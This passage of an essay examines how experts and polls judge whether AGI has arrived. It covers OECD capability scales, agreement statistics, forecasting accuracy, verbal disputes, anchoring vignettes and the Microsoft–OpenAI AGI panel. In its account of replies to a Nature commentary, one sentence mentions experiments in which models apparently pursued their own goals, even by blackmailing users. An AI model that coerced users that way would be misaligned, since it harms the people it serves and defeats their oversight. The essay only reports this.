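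The experts' forecasts are easier to check. In both literacy and numeracy, most experts expected AI to be able to answer every question by 2026. The OECD could now test this by giving the questions to a current model, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

The OECD has made more use of real models with PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. In 2022 it asked a larger group of experts to rate AI on PISA science questions, and its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) reports such ratings alongside GPT-3.5's performance. *Putting AI to the test*, also from the OECD, compares GPT models' results on PISA reading, mathematics and science questions with those of students. These tests avoid the PIAAC panel's main problem because everyone knows which model is being tested, but they can't show what the panel's imaginary system would have scored. The OECD concluded from its trials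 that relying on expert judgement alone was difficult, especially in new areas, and decided to combine it with direct measurements.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

When researchers can't check ratings against performance, they often report inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters give the same answers. The 78% and 62% in the table measure this simply, as the average size of the majority across questions. For example, if ten experts split six to four on one question and eight to two on another, the average majority is 70%.

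Some agreement would be expected even if the experts had guessed. A typical numeracy question had about 13 votes, excluding "maybe" and "don't know" answers. If 13 people tossed coins, the larger side would contain about 61% of them on average, almost the same as the 62% the OECD found. Many experts gave nearly the same answer to question after question, so they were not guessing. But on a typical question, knowing one expert's vote would have helped little in predicting another's. Literacy questions had about nine votes each, and coin tosses would produce an average majority of 64%, well below the actual 78%.

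Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for chance. Suppose two experts judge whether a model can answer ten questions. Both say yes to six questions and no to two, and they split on the remaining two, with each saying yes to one of them. They agree on eight out of ten, or 80%. Since each says yes seven times, they would agree 58% of the time if they had answered independently at those rates (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

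(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance, and 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Now suppose the model answers all ten questions correctly. Each expert was right about seven of them. They agreed on the two questions where both said no, but both were wrong. If the second expert had copied the first, kappa would have been 1, but each would still have been right about only seven.

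This can happen even if experts don't copy one another, because they read the same papers and may all have tried the same outdated model. Very precise instructions can also make a panel agree. They make its ratings easier to interpret but don't add to its members' knowledge of AI. Low agreement is more informative in one respect, because if two experts give opposite answers to the same question about the same system, one of them must be wrong. In the numeracy study, the experts were not rating the same system, so their disagreement doesn't show that any of them was wrong.

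### Nine scales instead of one verdict

The OECD's later work gives up the idea of a single score. In *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, the OECD (2025) rates AI separately in nine domains:

- language
- vision
- creativity
- problem solving
- learning, memory and knowledge
- critical thinking and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking)
- social interaction
- robotic intelligence
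- manipulation (handling objects)

The OECD's scale for each domain has five levels towards full human equivalence, with the abilities hardest for AI to achieve near the top. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" also grades performance in steps, but it places a whole system on one grid. On the OECD's scales, a system's level depends on what it can do "accurately and consistently", so a model that usually writes well but sometimes invents facts could rank lower than its best work suggests.

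The OECD developed the scales over five years with AI researchers, psychologists and other specialists. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report, and another 25 reviewed them. More people contributed than in the PIAAC panel, but the OECD published a single level instead of separate ratings like the panel's 11, so readers can't tell how many contributors would have chosen a different level. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness, which appears in the technical report but not among the nine indicators released in June 2025. Raters can therefore score a chatbot's language or problem solving without deciding whether it has experiences.

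GPT-4o reached level 3 for language, according to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, a news item on the framework's launch. The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024, seven months before it published them, so anyone who cites that level in late 2026 as the current state of AI is using a rating almost two years old.

The OECD called the first release of its indicators a beta version, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping them up to date as one of the team's two priorities for 2026. The OECD does not appear to have published new levels for the systems of 2026. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) uses the scales to compare AI's abilities with what different occupations require. It finds that some jobs are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine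 vision.

Separate ratings for each domain let readers apply their own definition of AGI. Someone whose definition covers only computer work can ignore manipulation and robotic intelligence, while someone who includes physical tasks will look at those two first. If they disagree about whether a system is AGI, each can point to which domains led to their conclusion.

Averaging the ratings would lose this information. A system at level 5 in five domains and level 1 in the other four has the same average, 3.2, as a system at level 3 in seven domains and level 4 in two. The first is at the top of the scale in most domains but can do very little in the rest, while the second is middling at everything. Employers would use them for quite different work, and few definitions of AGI would treat them alike.

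Averaging also treats every step on a scale as the same size. The numbers 1 to 5 only show the order of the levels, and moving from level 4 to level 5 might be a far greater advance than moving from 1 to 2. If level 5 counted as ten points instead of five, the first system's average would rise to 6.0 and the second's would stay at 3.2, even though neither system had changed.

Combining ratings across domains makes more sense when it serves a particular purpose. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the exposure measure treats an occupation as more exposed when the gap between its requirements and AI's abilities is small. Translators' and plumbers' jobs have different requirements, so the same nine ratings can produce a small gap for one and a large gap for the other. AGI has no agreed list of requirements to compare the ratings against.

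### Do experts know what the best systems can do?

Even with a clear scale, experts can only rate AI correctly if they know what current systems can do. AI Impacts' surveys suggest that many researchers may not. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked them when AI would be able to do particular tasks, including writing a history essay that would earn high marks at secondary school and pass a plagiarism check, and writing readable code for a simple sorting algorithm. GPT-4 had been out for seven months and could arguably do both, yet the combined forecasts put both in the future.

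This is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers that starts from zero on the day of the survey, so the combined date has to be later than the survey even if many respondents think the task is already possible. A researcher could also have known GPT-4 well and thought its essays too bland for high marks. To find out what researchers know, a survey would have to offer "already possible" as an answer and include some tasks that other people had tested the latest models on.

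Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI scientists, economists and other specialists. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems from elite competitions. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, had found that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

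GPT-5.2's score of 33% apparently fulfilled the experts' forecast for 2030 about five years early, but it was for problems from the third quarter of 2025, and the benchmark's organisers keep adding new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that models may score lower on later sets, although it will count the 33% when it marks the forecasts. According to a reader's comment below the article, the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points, so the model's success rate on similar problems could be much closer to 14% than the headline figures suggest.

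According to the same comment, the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, or about 7%. An expert who knew this and forecast 14% expected the score to double within about a year, so the mistake would have been about how fast AI was improving rather than what it could already do. The result therefore casts more doubt on forecasts of AGI than on judgments of current AI. However, experts who have not looked at the latest models for a year or so are in effect forecasting from old information when they rate "current AI", and they are likely to underestimate it for the same reason.

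In an earlier paper, from September 2025, the institute also found that both experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

Forecasters do not always make this mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and fairly close on two tests of computer use and programming. The only large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some of the forecasters who explained their Cybench forecasts had expected the test to be hard and had not extended the existing trend. Epoch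 AI later changed the best score on the computer-use test from 66.3% to 72.6%.

Researchers therefore can't correct an expert survey by adding a fixed number of points for excessive caution. The correction would have been about 20 points for Cybench and close to zero for FrontierMath in the same year. Researchers can't calculate a correction for a question like "Is current AI generally intelligent?", because there is no later score to compare the answers with.

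## Do people who disagree about AGI disagree about AI or about the word?

Two experts can agree on everything GPT-6 Astra can do and still give a pollster opposite answers about whether it is AGI, because one has a higher standard for the term. They can also share a standard but disagree about what the system can do. The answers to a yes-or-no question look the same in both cases, so a pollster has to ask a further question to tell which kind of disagreement it is.

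### A belief and a threshold

Suppose each respondent i believes a system has capability cᵢ and has a threshold tᵢ for how capable a system must be to count as AGI. They call the system AGI when cᵢ ≥ tᵢ. We can measure both as the share of a long list of tasks that a system does at human level.

Two panels of 100 experts could both produce the headline "40% of experts say AGI is here" for different reasons. On the first panel, everyone believes the system does 70% of the tasks at human level, but 40 experts set their threshold for AGI below 70% and 60 set it above. On the second, everyone sets the threshold at 90%, but only 40 believe the system reaches it. The headline figure alone doesn't show whether the experts disagree about the word or about the system.

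The panels would respond very differently to new information, though. Suppose someone runs the whole list and proves to everyone that the system does exactly 70% of it. Or suppose instead that everyone agrees on a threshold of 90%.

| | Different thresholds | Different beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Original share saying yes | 40% | 40% |
| After a test shows that the system does 70% | 40% | 0% |
| After everyone adopts a 90% threshold | 0% | 40% |

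Testing the system would not change any answers in the panel with different thresholds, because its members already knew the result. The members of the panel with different beliefs already shared a definition, so agreeing on one would not change their answers either.

People who give the same answer may also disagree. Someone who sets the threshold for AGI at 50% of tasks and thinks a system does 60% will say yes, and so will someone who sets it at 90% and thinks the system does 95%. Their answers match in the poll even though their estimates of what the system can do differ by 35 points.

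The model oversimplifies by treating capability as a single number. Suppose two experts agree that a system does 95% of short tasks and 45% of long projects at human level, and both would call it AGI at an overall score of 70% or above. One weights the two kinds of work equally and gets 70% (0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 45), which meets the threshold. The other gives long projects three-quarters of the weight and gets 57.5% (0.25 × 95 + 0.75 × 45), so they disagree about whether the system is AGI. Much of the disagreement about a system as uneven as Astra could come from differences in weighting.

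### Taking the word away

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a test for telling disagreements about words from disagreements about the world. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. In his opening example, taken from William James, people dispute whether a man goes round a squirrel when he walks round a tree and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to one side, then behind. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

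People often can't say what they mean by a word, so Chalmers proposes a method that doesn't require definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about as part of the same dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably verbal. For example, people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find, once they stop saying "planet", that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else relevant.

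Suppose an engineer says that Astra is AGI and a colleague says it isn't, and we forbid them to say "AGI", "general intelligence" or "human-level". They agree that Astra can do almost any one-hour task at a computer and that it can't cook a meal. If they also agree about everything else Astra can and can't do, they disagree only about the word. But if the engineer thinks Astra could keep a small company's accounts for a year without help, and the colleague doubts it, they disagree about AI.

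That disagreement is part of the original one only if settling it, either way, would lead both of them, if they were reasonable, to agree on whether Astra is AGI. If Astra kept perfect accounts for a year and the colleague still refused to call it AGI because it couldn't cook, then the accounts were not the reason for their dispute.

Chalmers stresses that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another, so there is no general answer to whether the argument about AGI is "just semantics". *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI has arrived to unstated differences in definition. That is plausible, but it would take measurement to find out how much of the disagreement would disappear if people stated their definitions.

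The dispute over whether GPT-4 showed early signs of AGI looks mostly verbal, though some of it may have been about the model itself. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. They reported that it could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did and disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. But people could agree that GPT-4 had answered a question correctly without agreeing that the task was novel. If the model had seen something similar in training, its answer would be weaker evidence of how well it could handle an unfamiliar problem.

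### Numbering the definitions

Chalmers suggests a variation for arguments about what something *is*, which he calls the subscript gambit. When two people define a term differently, he gives each definition its own numbered version of the term and asks whether the two people disagree about anything stated in the new terms.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, which is thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which is thinking in the way people do. Two people might agree that a model is human-level but not human-like, and disagree only about which of these should be called AGI. Or they might disagree about whether a machine can be human-level without being human-like. One may expect a machine that doesn't think as people do to fail whenever a situation is unfamiliar, while the other expects it to cope. This second disagreement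 is about AI, since either prediction could turn out to be wrong.

*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) observes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would seem to be to declare it over. That isn't always possible, because sometimes a great deal depends on a word. Chalmers gives the examples of contracts, laws, and terms such as "torture" that carry a moral judgement. A great deal also depended on the term "AGI" in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. According to press reports cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), OpenAI would have achieved AGI under the agreement only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Two lawyers could have agreed on everything Astra can do and still disputed whether it was AGI, with a lot of money at stake. Scientific American notes that some official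 AI strategies and policies also refer to AGI, so the definition chosen could affect which systems a rule covers.

### Four scholars who say yes

The most prominent recent argument for "yes" is a commentary in *Nature* from February 2026, seven months before Astra's release. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, conclude that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. The four scholars work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. (One of them is the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen of the Turing-test study.)

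Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports an argument based on a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to this argument, any exact threshold is arbitrary, but we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic.

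Much of the argument by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues is about what general intelligence does not require. An article by Erika Johnson for the University of California lists perfection, mastery of every field, a human way of thinking, and abilities beyond those of people as unnecessary. No individual has the first two, and Chen and colleagues object to asking more of a machine than of a person. Chen, the lead author, concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

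Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which almost no human has made. They say the best models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't think general intelligence requires the third.

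In terms of the model, they argue both that many people set the threshold too high and that AI models are more capable than sceptics believe, so replies to the commentary dispute different parts of it. Some replies appeared in *Nature* and elsewhere, and others are informal comments by philosophers and other readers below the Daily Nous report.

### Disagreements about the definition

Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task. They don't think this matters, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers whenever someone asks. Will Conner, one of the commenters, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations. Both sides could be right about how chatbots behave, so their dispute seems to be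 mostly about the word. Another exchange was about what the models were doing. A commenter mentioned experiments in which models had appeared to pursue their own goals, even by blackmailing users, and someone replied that chatbots only imitate writing from their training data.

Chen and colleagues call the objection that language models have no body anthropocentric, since we would regard an alien who communicated only by radio as intelligent. Another commenter, Daniel Story, replies that the alien might well be intelligent without having general intelligence as they define it, because their definition is about the tasks a human can do, and some of those involve controlling a body. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a similar slip, from talking about general intelligence to using the term AGI. Numbering the definitions would help. If AGI₁ covers the full range of human cognitive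 tasks and AGI₂ covers only those that need no body, Story and Chen and colleagues may agree about which of these a chatbot could be.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think economic definitions of AGI weaken the original idea, and they accuse the commentary of redefining the term too. For the original idea, they cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which concerns an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. But *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes a 1997 definition by Mark Gubrud that requires a system to reason with general knowledge and to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. So at least one early definition included usefulness for work. A definition's age also doesn't make it more likely to be the one a survey respondent has in mind.

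Kenny Easwaran raised the most basic definitional objection. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside Alison Gopnik's view that nobody does. They believe Turing would have made the same assumption, but Easwaran isn't convinced. Turing had a precise idea of a universal *computer*, one that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, but it is unclear whether he would have applied universality to intelligence. In the belief-and-threshold model, someone who agrees with Gopnik has a threshold that no machine could reach.

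### Disagreements about the evidence

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dispute how much the models can do. They argue that companies increasingly train models on benchmarks or similar material, so high scores may not carry over to real situations that differ even modestly from the tests. According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a model may also have learned a shortcut that works only on the test.

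The two sides would still disagree if nobody used the word "AGI". We could ask both how many of 100 unpublished tasks, taken from ordinary jobs, a given model would complete without help. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up, check and correct their work, so they would presumably give a much lower number than Chen and colleagues. Running the tasks would show who was closer. The answer would also depend on the model, and we can't learn how Astra would do from a reply written in early 2026.

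Other critics doubt that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence at all. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary's argument to functionalism, roughly the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does, not what it is made of. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation could, in principle, handle any task done through a keyboard, yet nobody would call the table intelligent.

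Maudlin also argued that we can draw different conclusions from the same behaviour in a person and a machine without being biased. A glance is usually enough to tell that fruit in a grocer's shop is real, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations. Engineers have worked hard to make language models produce humanlike text, so Maudlin thinks a model's output is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same output from a person.

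In a short *Nature* letter, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) goes further and argues that a language model's basic principle, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, already explains its behaviour, so there is no need to suppose that it understands anything. On this view, showing that a system was AGI would require behaviour that its known mechanism could not fully explain. But everything a machine does results from its mechanism, so the better engineers understood a machine, the harder it would be for that machine to qualify, however capable it was.

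Johnson quotes Leon Bergen as saying that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. This is compatible with Vannacci's view, although it sounds like a contradiction. Vannacci accepts that the models' internal complexity makes it hard to retrace how they produce an output, and Bergen presumably knows that they predict text. They agree on most of the facts about how the models work but disagree about what we can infer from them.

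Chalmers's test is harder to apply to Maudlin, who could accept every prediction Chen and colleagues make about what a model will do and still deny that it is intelligent. If we then forbid "intelligent", "understands" and "thinks", he may have no words left to state the disagreement, but that wouldn't show that the two sides agree. Chalmers allows for this exception, which he calls vocabulary exhaustion, but he thinks it is rare and arises only for especially basic concepts. Whether intelligence is one of these is open to dispute. Poll respondents who think like Maudlin may therefore say that current AI systems aren't AGI even if they consider those systems very capable.

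### Disagreements about weight

In the remaining disputes, both sides agree that the models have a particular weakness but disagree about how much it matters. Chen and colleagues say that false statements by language models don't rule out general intelligence, because people also have false memories and assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi replied on Daily Nous that the models' mistakes are completely different from people's. Another commenter added that a human professor can say roughly where their knowledge runs out, while a model's errors are unpredictable. Researchers can test this last claim by comparing how confident a model says it is with how often it is right.

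They also disagree about whether it matters that a child learns a language from far less data than a model needs. Chen and colleagues compare this to chess, where a master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who took a single year. Freschi thinks the difference is too large for that comparison, and takes it as a sign that children recognise patterns while models rely on sheer quantity of data. So their dispute is partly about how models work, as well as how much weight to give this difference.

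Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and they find such modest effects hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But this is a forecast, and it depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do. Chen and colleagues deny that profitability is part of intelligence, so the two sides could agree about the economic figures and still disagree about whether current AI is AGI.

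The table sorts the main objections and lists what might bring the two sides closer. Several objections also belong partly under another heading.

| Objection to saying that AGI exists | Mainly about | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Models don't form their own goals | Definition | Deciding whether the term requires this |
| Models have no body | Definition | Stating whether physical tasks count |
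| Benchmark scores overstate ability | Evidence | Tests on unpublished, realistic tasks |
| A known mechanism explains the output | Evidence | Agreeing what would count as evidence of understanding |
| Models confidently state falsehoods | Weight | Measuring how often this ruins a task |
| Models need vast amounts of data | Weight | Measuring how quickly a trained model learns something new |

A poll would record all of these critics as a "no".

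### Asking about the threshold directly

The simplest remedy is to ask about each part of the model separately. A pollster could show respondents a list of 100 varied tasks and ask how many the best current AI can do as well as a person, then how many a system would have to do before they would call it AGI. Members of the imaginary panel who differ only in their thresholds would all answer 70 to the first question and disagree on the second, while those who differ only in their beliefs about AI would disagree on the first and agree on the second.

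The pollster can also check the two numbers against whether the respondent says AGI exists. Someone who says that AI can do 70 of the tasks and that AGI requires 60 should say that it does. If they don't, they probably have a requirement that isn't on the list, such as consciousness or a body, and the pollster could ask what it is.

Asking people to define AGI is useful but less reliable, since many people can use a word without being able to define it. Hypothetical questions may work better. The pollster could ask those who said no, "Suppose AI could complete any office project without supervision. Would you then say that AGI exists?", and then ask similar questions about learning, reliability and physical work. Each answer shows whether a particular weakness is the reason the respondent said no. This is close to Chalmers's test for whether one dispute is part of another.

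It also helps to ask how well AI performs at separate abilities. Researchers in the survey by Højer and colleagues largely agreed on which criteria mattered for intelligence, but they answered by ticking boxes, so the survey didn't measure how much of each they required. A scale from "poor" to "excellent" would give more detail and reduce the problem of different thresholds, but it wouldn't remove it, because one person's "good" may be another's "excellent".

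### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced a technique for this problem. The paper begins with a puzzle from the economist Amartya Sen. Of all Indian states, Kerala has the highest life expectancy and also the highest rate of *reported* illness, while people in states with poor medical care, such as Bihar, report the least. People in the United States report even more illness than those in Kerala. People with better education and medical care probably have a stricter idea of good health, so the low rate of reported illness in Bihar doesn't show that people there are healthier.

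King and colleagues ask people to rate themselves and then to rate several imaginary people, described in short "anchoring vignettes", on the same scale. To measure how much influence people have over their government, for instance, they describe five people who all lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks likely to win. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. Respondents rate how much say each of the five has in getting the government to act, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Every respondent reads about the same Moses, so if one gives him "some say" and another gives him "no say at all", they are using the scale differently. Researchers can use these differences to correct the respondents' ratings of themselves.

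To apply this to AI, a pollster could ask how generally intelligent today's best AI is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and ask the same about three imaginary systems:

- System A translates and summarises documents well, but can do nothing else.
- System B does most one-hour office tasks as well as a trained person, but often fails at projects that take weeks.
- System C does almost any computer-based job for months without supervision, and learns a new one as quickly as a person would.

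Suppose that three respondents answer as follows, and that each would call anything rated 4 or 5 AGI.

| | System A | System B | System C | Today's best AI | Where they place today's AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Level with B |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Level with B |
| Carl | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Level with A |

Ana says that AGI exists, and Ben and Carl say it doesn't. The vignettes show that Ben has the same opinion of today's AI as Ana but rates more strictly, while Carl uses the scale the same way Ana does but thinks today's AI is much less capable. Without the vignettes, their ratings of today's AI would make Ben and Carl appear to agree with each other and disagree with Ana.

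If 40 out of 100 respondents answered like Ana, 30 like Ben and 30 like Carl, the headline figure would again be 40%. After alignment, 70 would place today's AI level with System B and 30 level with System A. Half of the 60 who said no would therefore agree about what the technology can do with the 40 who said yes. The vignettes wouldn't show whether System B deserves to be called AGI, or whether today's AI is like System B.

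### What the method assumes

King and colleagues name two main assumptions. One is *response consistency*, which means that a respondent uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the thing the survey is about. With AI, this assumption would fail if people judged a real product more harshly than an anonymous imaginary one, perhaps because they dislike the company that makes it. It could also fail if they judged a familiar chatbot more leniently.

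*Vignette equivalence* means that, apart from random error, everyone understands each vignette the same way and sees it as describing the same level of a single quality. Critics doubt that this holds even for the vignettes used in health surveys. In a survey about AI, one respondent might take System B's "office tasks" to mean answering emails, and another might take them to mean drafting contracts. Pollsters can reduce the problem by describing particular tasks and testing the wording on a few people beforehand.

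The requirement of a single quality is the more serious difficulty. My three systems form a fairly clear order, but a robot that cooks and cleans as well as any person and can't read would be harder to place. Some people would put it above System B and others below System A because they weigh physical and mental work differently, even though neither group had misread the description. King and colleagues point out that their method also assumes that the quality exists and has a coherent meaning for everyone, which Gopnik denies about general intelligence.

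A pollster could avoid part of this problem by using separate sets of vignettes for separate abilities, such as managing long projects or learning new skills, as King and colleagues recommend for concepts with more than one dimension. The questionnaire would be long, but not every respondent would have to answer all of it. In *Comparability of self rated health*, Salomon, Tandon and Murray (2004) had 3,012 adults in six countries rate their own health but asked only 406 of them to rate the vignettes.

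The order of the questions also matters. King and colleagues recommend asking for the main rating first and then presenting the vignettes in random order. Showing System C first could make today's AI look weak by comparison, while showing System A first could make it look impressive. A pollster who wants respondents to know what the scale covers before they rate today's AI could show the vignettes first to a random half of the sample and check whether that half rates it differently.

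## Can a panel of experts decide whether AGI has arrived?

A panel can settle whether AGI has arrived for people who agreed in advance to accept its verdict, much as an arbitrator settles a contract dispute, but it is harder to show that the verdict is correct. Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed to use such a panel, with billions of dollars at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute has also made a forecast that defines AGI as having arrived when most members of its own expert panel agree that it has.

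### The panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the wording became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. A 2023 agreement reportedly added the $100 billion profit test. Until October 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, even though Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into the company.

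On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an "independent expert panel" would then have to verify it. Both companies published the same summary of the new terms, several of which depended on AGI (Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025).

| Right or payment | How long it would last |
|---|---|
| The revenue-sharing agreement | Until the panel verified AGI |
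| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers | Until AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI |

Under these terms, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. A panel independent of both companies was a sensible answer to that conflict, but it could not start a review on its own. If OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it, perhaps to avoid regulators' attention, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

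Outsiders also could not judge the panel's quality because, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not disclose who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* adds that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and planned to "define what that means" when the time came. A company that defines its goal after building the system can call almost any result a success.

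The contract may have been clearer than the public summary. In a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that neither the "contractual definition of AGI" nor the process for applying it had changed, but did not give the definition. If it was still the 2019 wording, the panel would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant, and the losing company could have challenged its answer. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* calls the arrangement "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

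The panel seems to have lost its purpose before it gave a verdict. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. Greg Brockman said in September that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports both accounts.

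The two companies best placed to design a test for AGI used a panel for about six months, then replaced it with dates and a cap on payments. A date is much easier to enforce than a verdict on AGI, but the change doesn't prove that a panel can't work. The Decoder reports that the immediate reason for renegotiating was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud.

### AGI as whatever most of a panel agrees is AGI

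The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing group of specialists called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It also asked when this would happen if it did.

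Under the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

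The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

News reports could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast, the chance of a majority by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The chance would reach 50% in about 2057. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly like this, but accounting for the 20% chance clearly moves the dates later.

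The definition is demanding, since a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants at their work would still fail if it could not do the same for, say, diplomats. The definition is also more precise than most, because it specifies the human standard, the share of tasks and the price. But a footnote in the same article words it differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A panel would need to know which version it was voting on, because a system that beat 95% of professionals at everything, but never the best of them, would meet only the first.

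The make-up of the panel matters too. The 277 experts who responded to an earlier round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. A majority of them could have declared AGI without any computer scientist's vote. There is a case for including economists, because LEAP's definition is about occupations and economists may know more than computer scientists about what people do at work. But few members of any profession could say from experience whether a machine outperforms the best tenth of both actuaries and translators.

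### Predicting what colleagues will say

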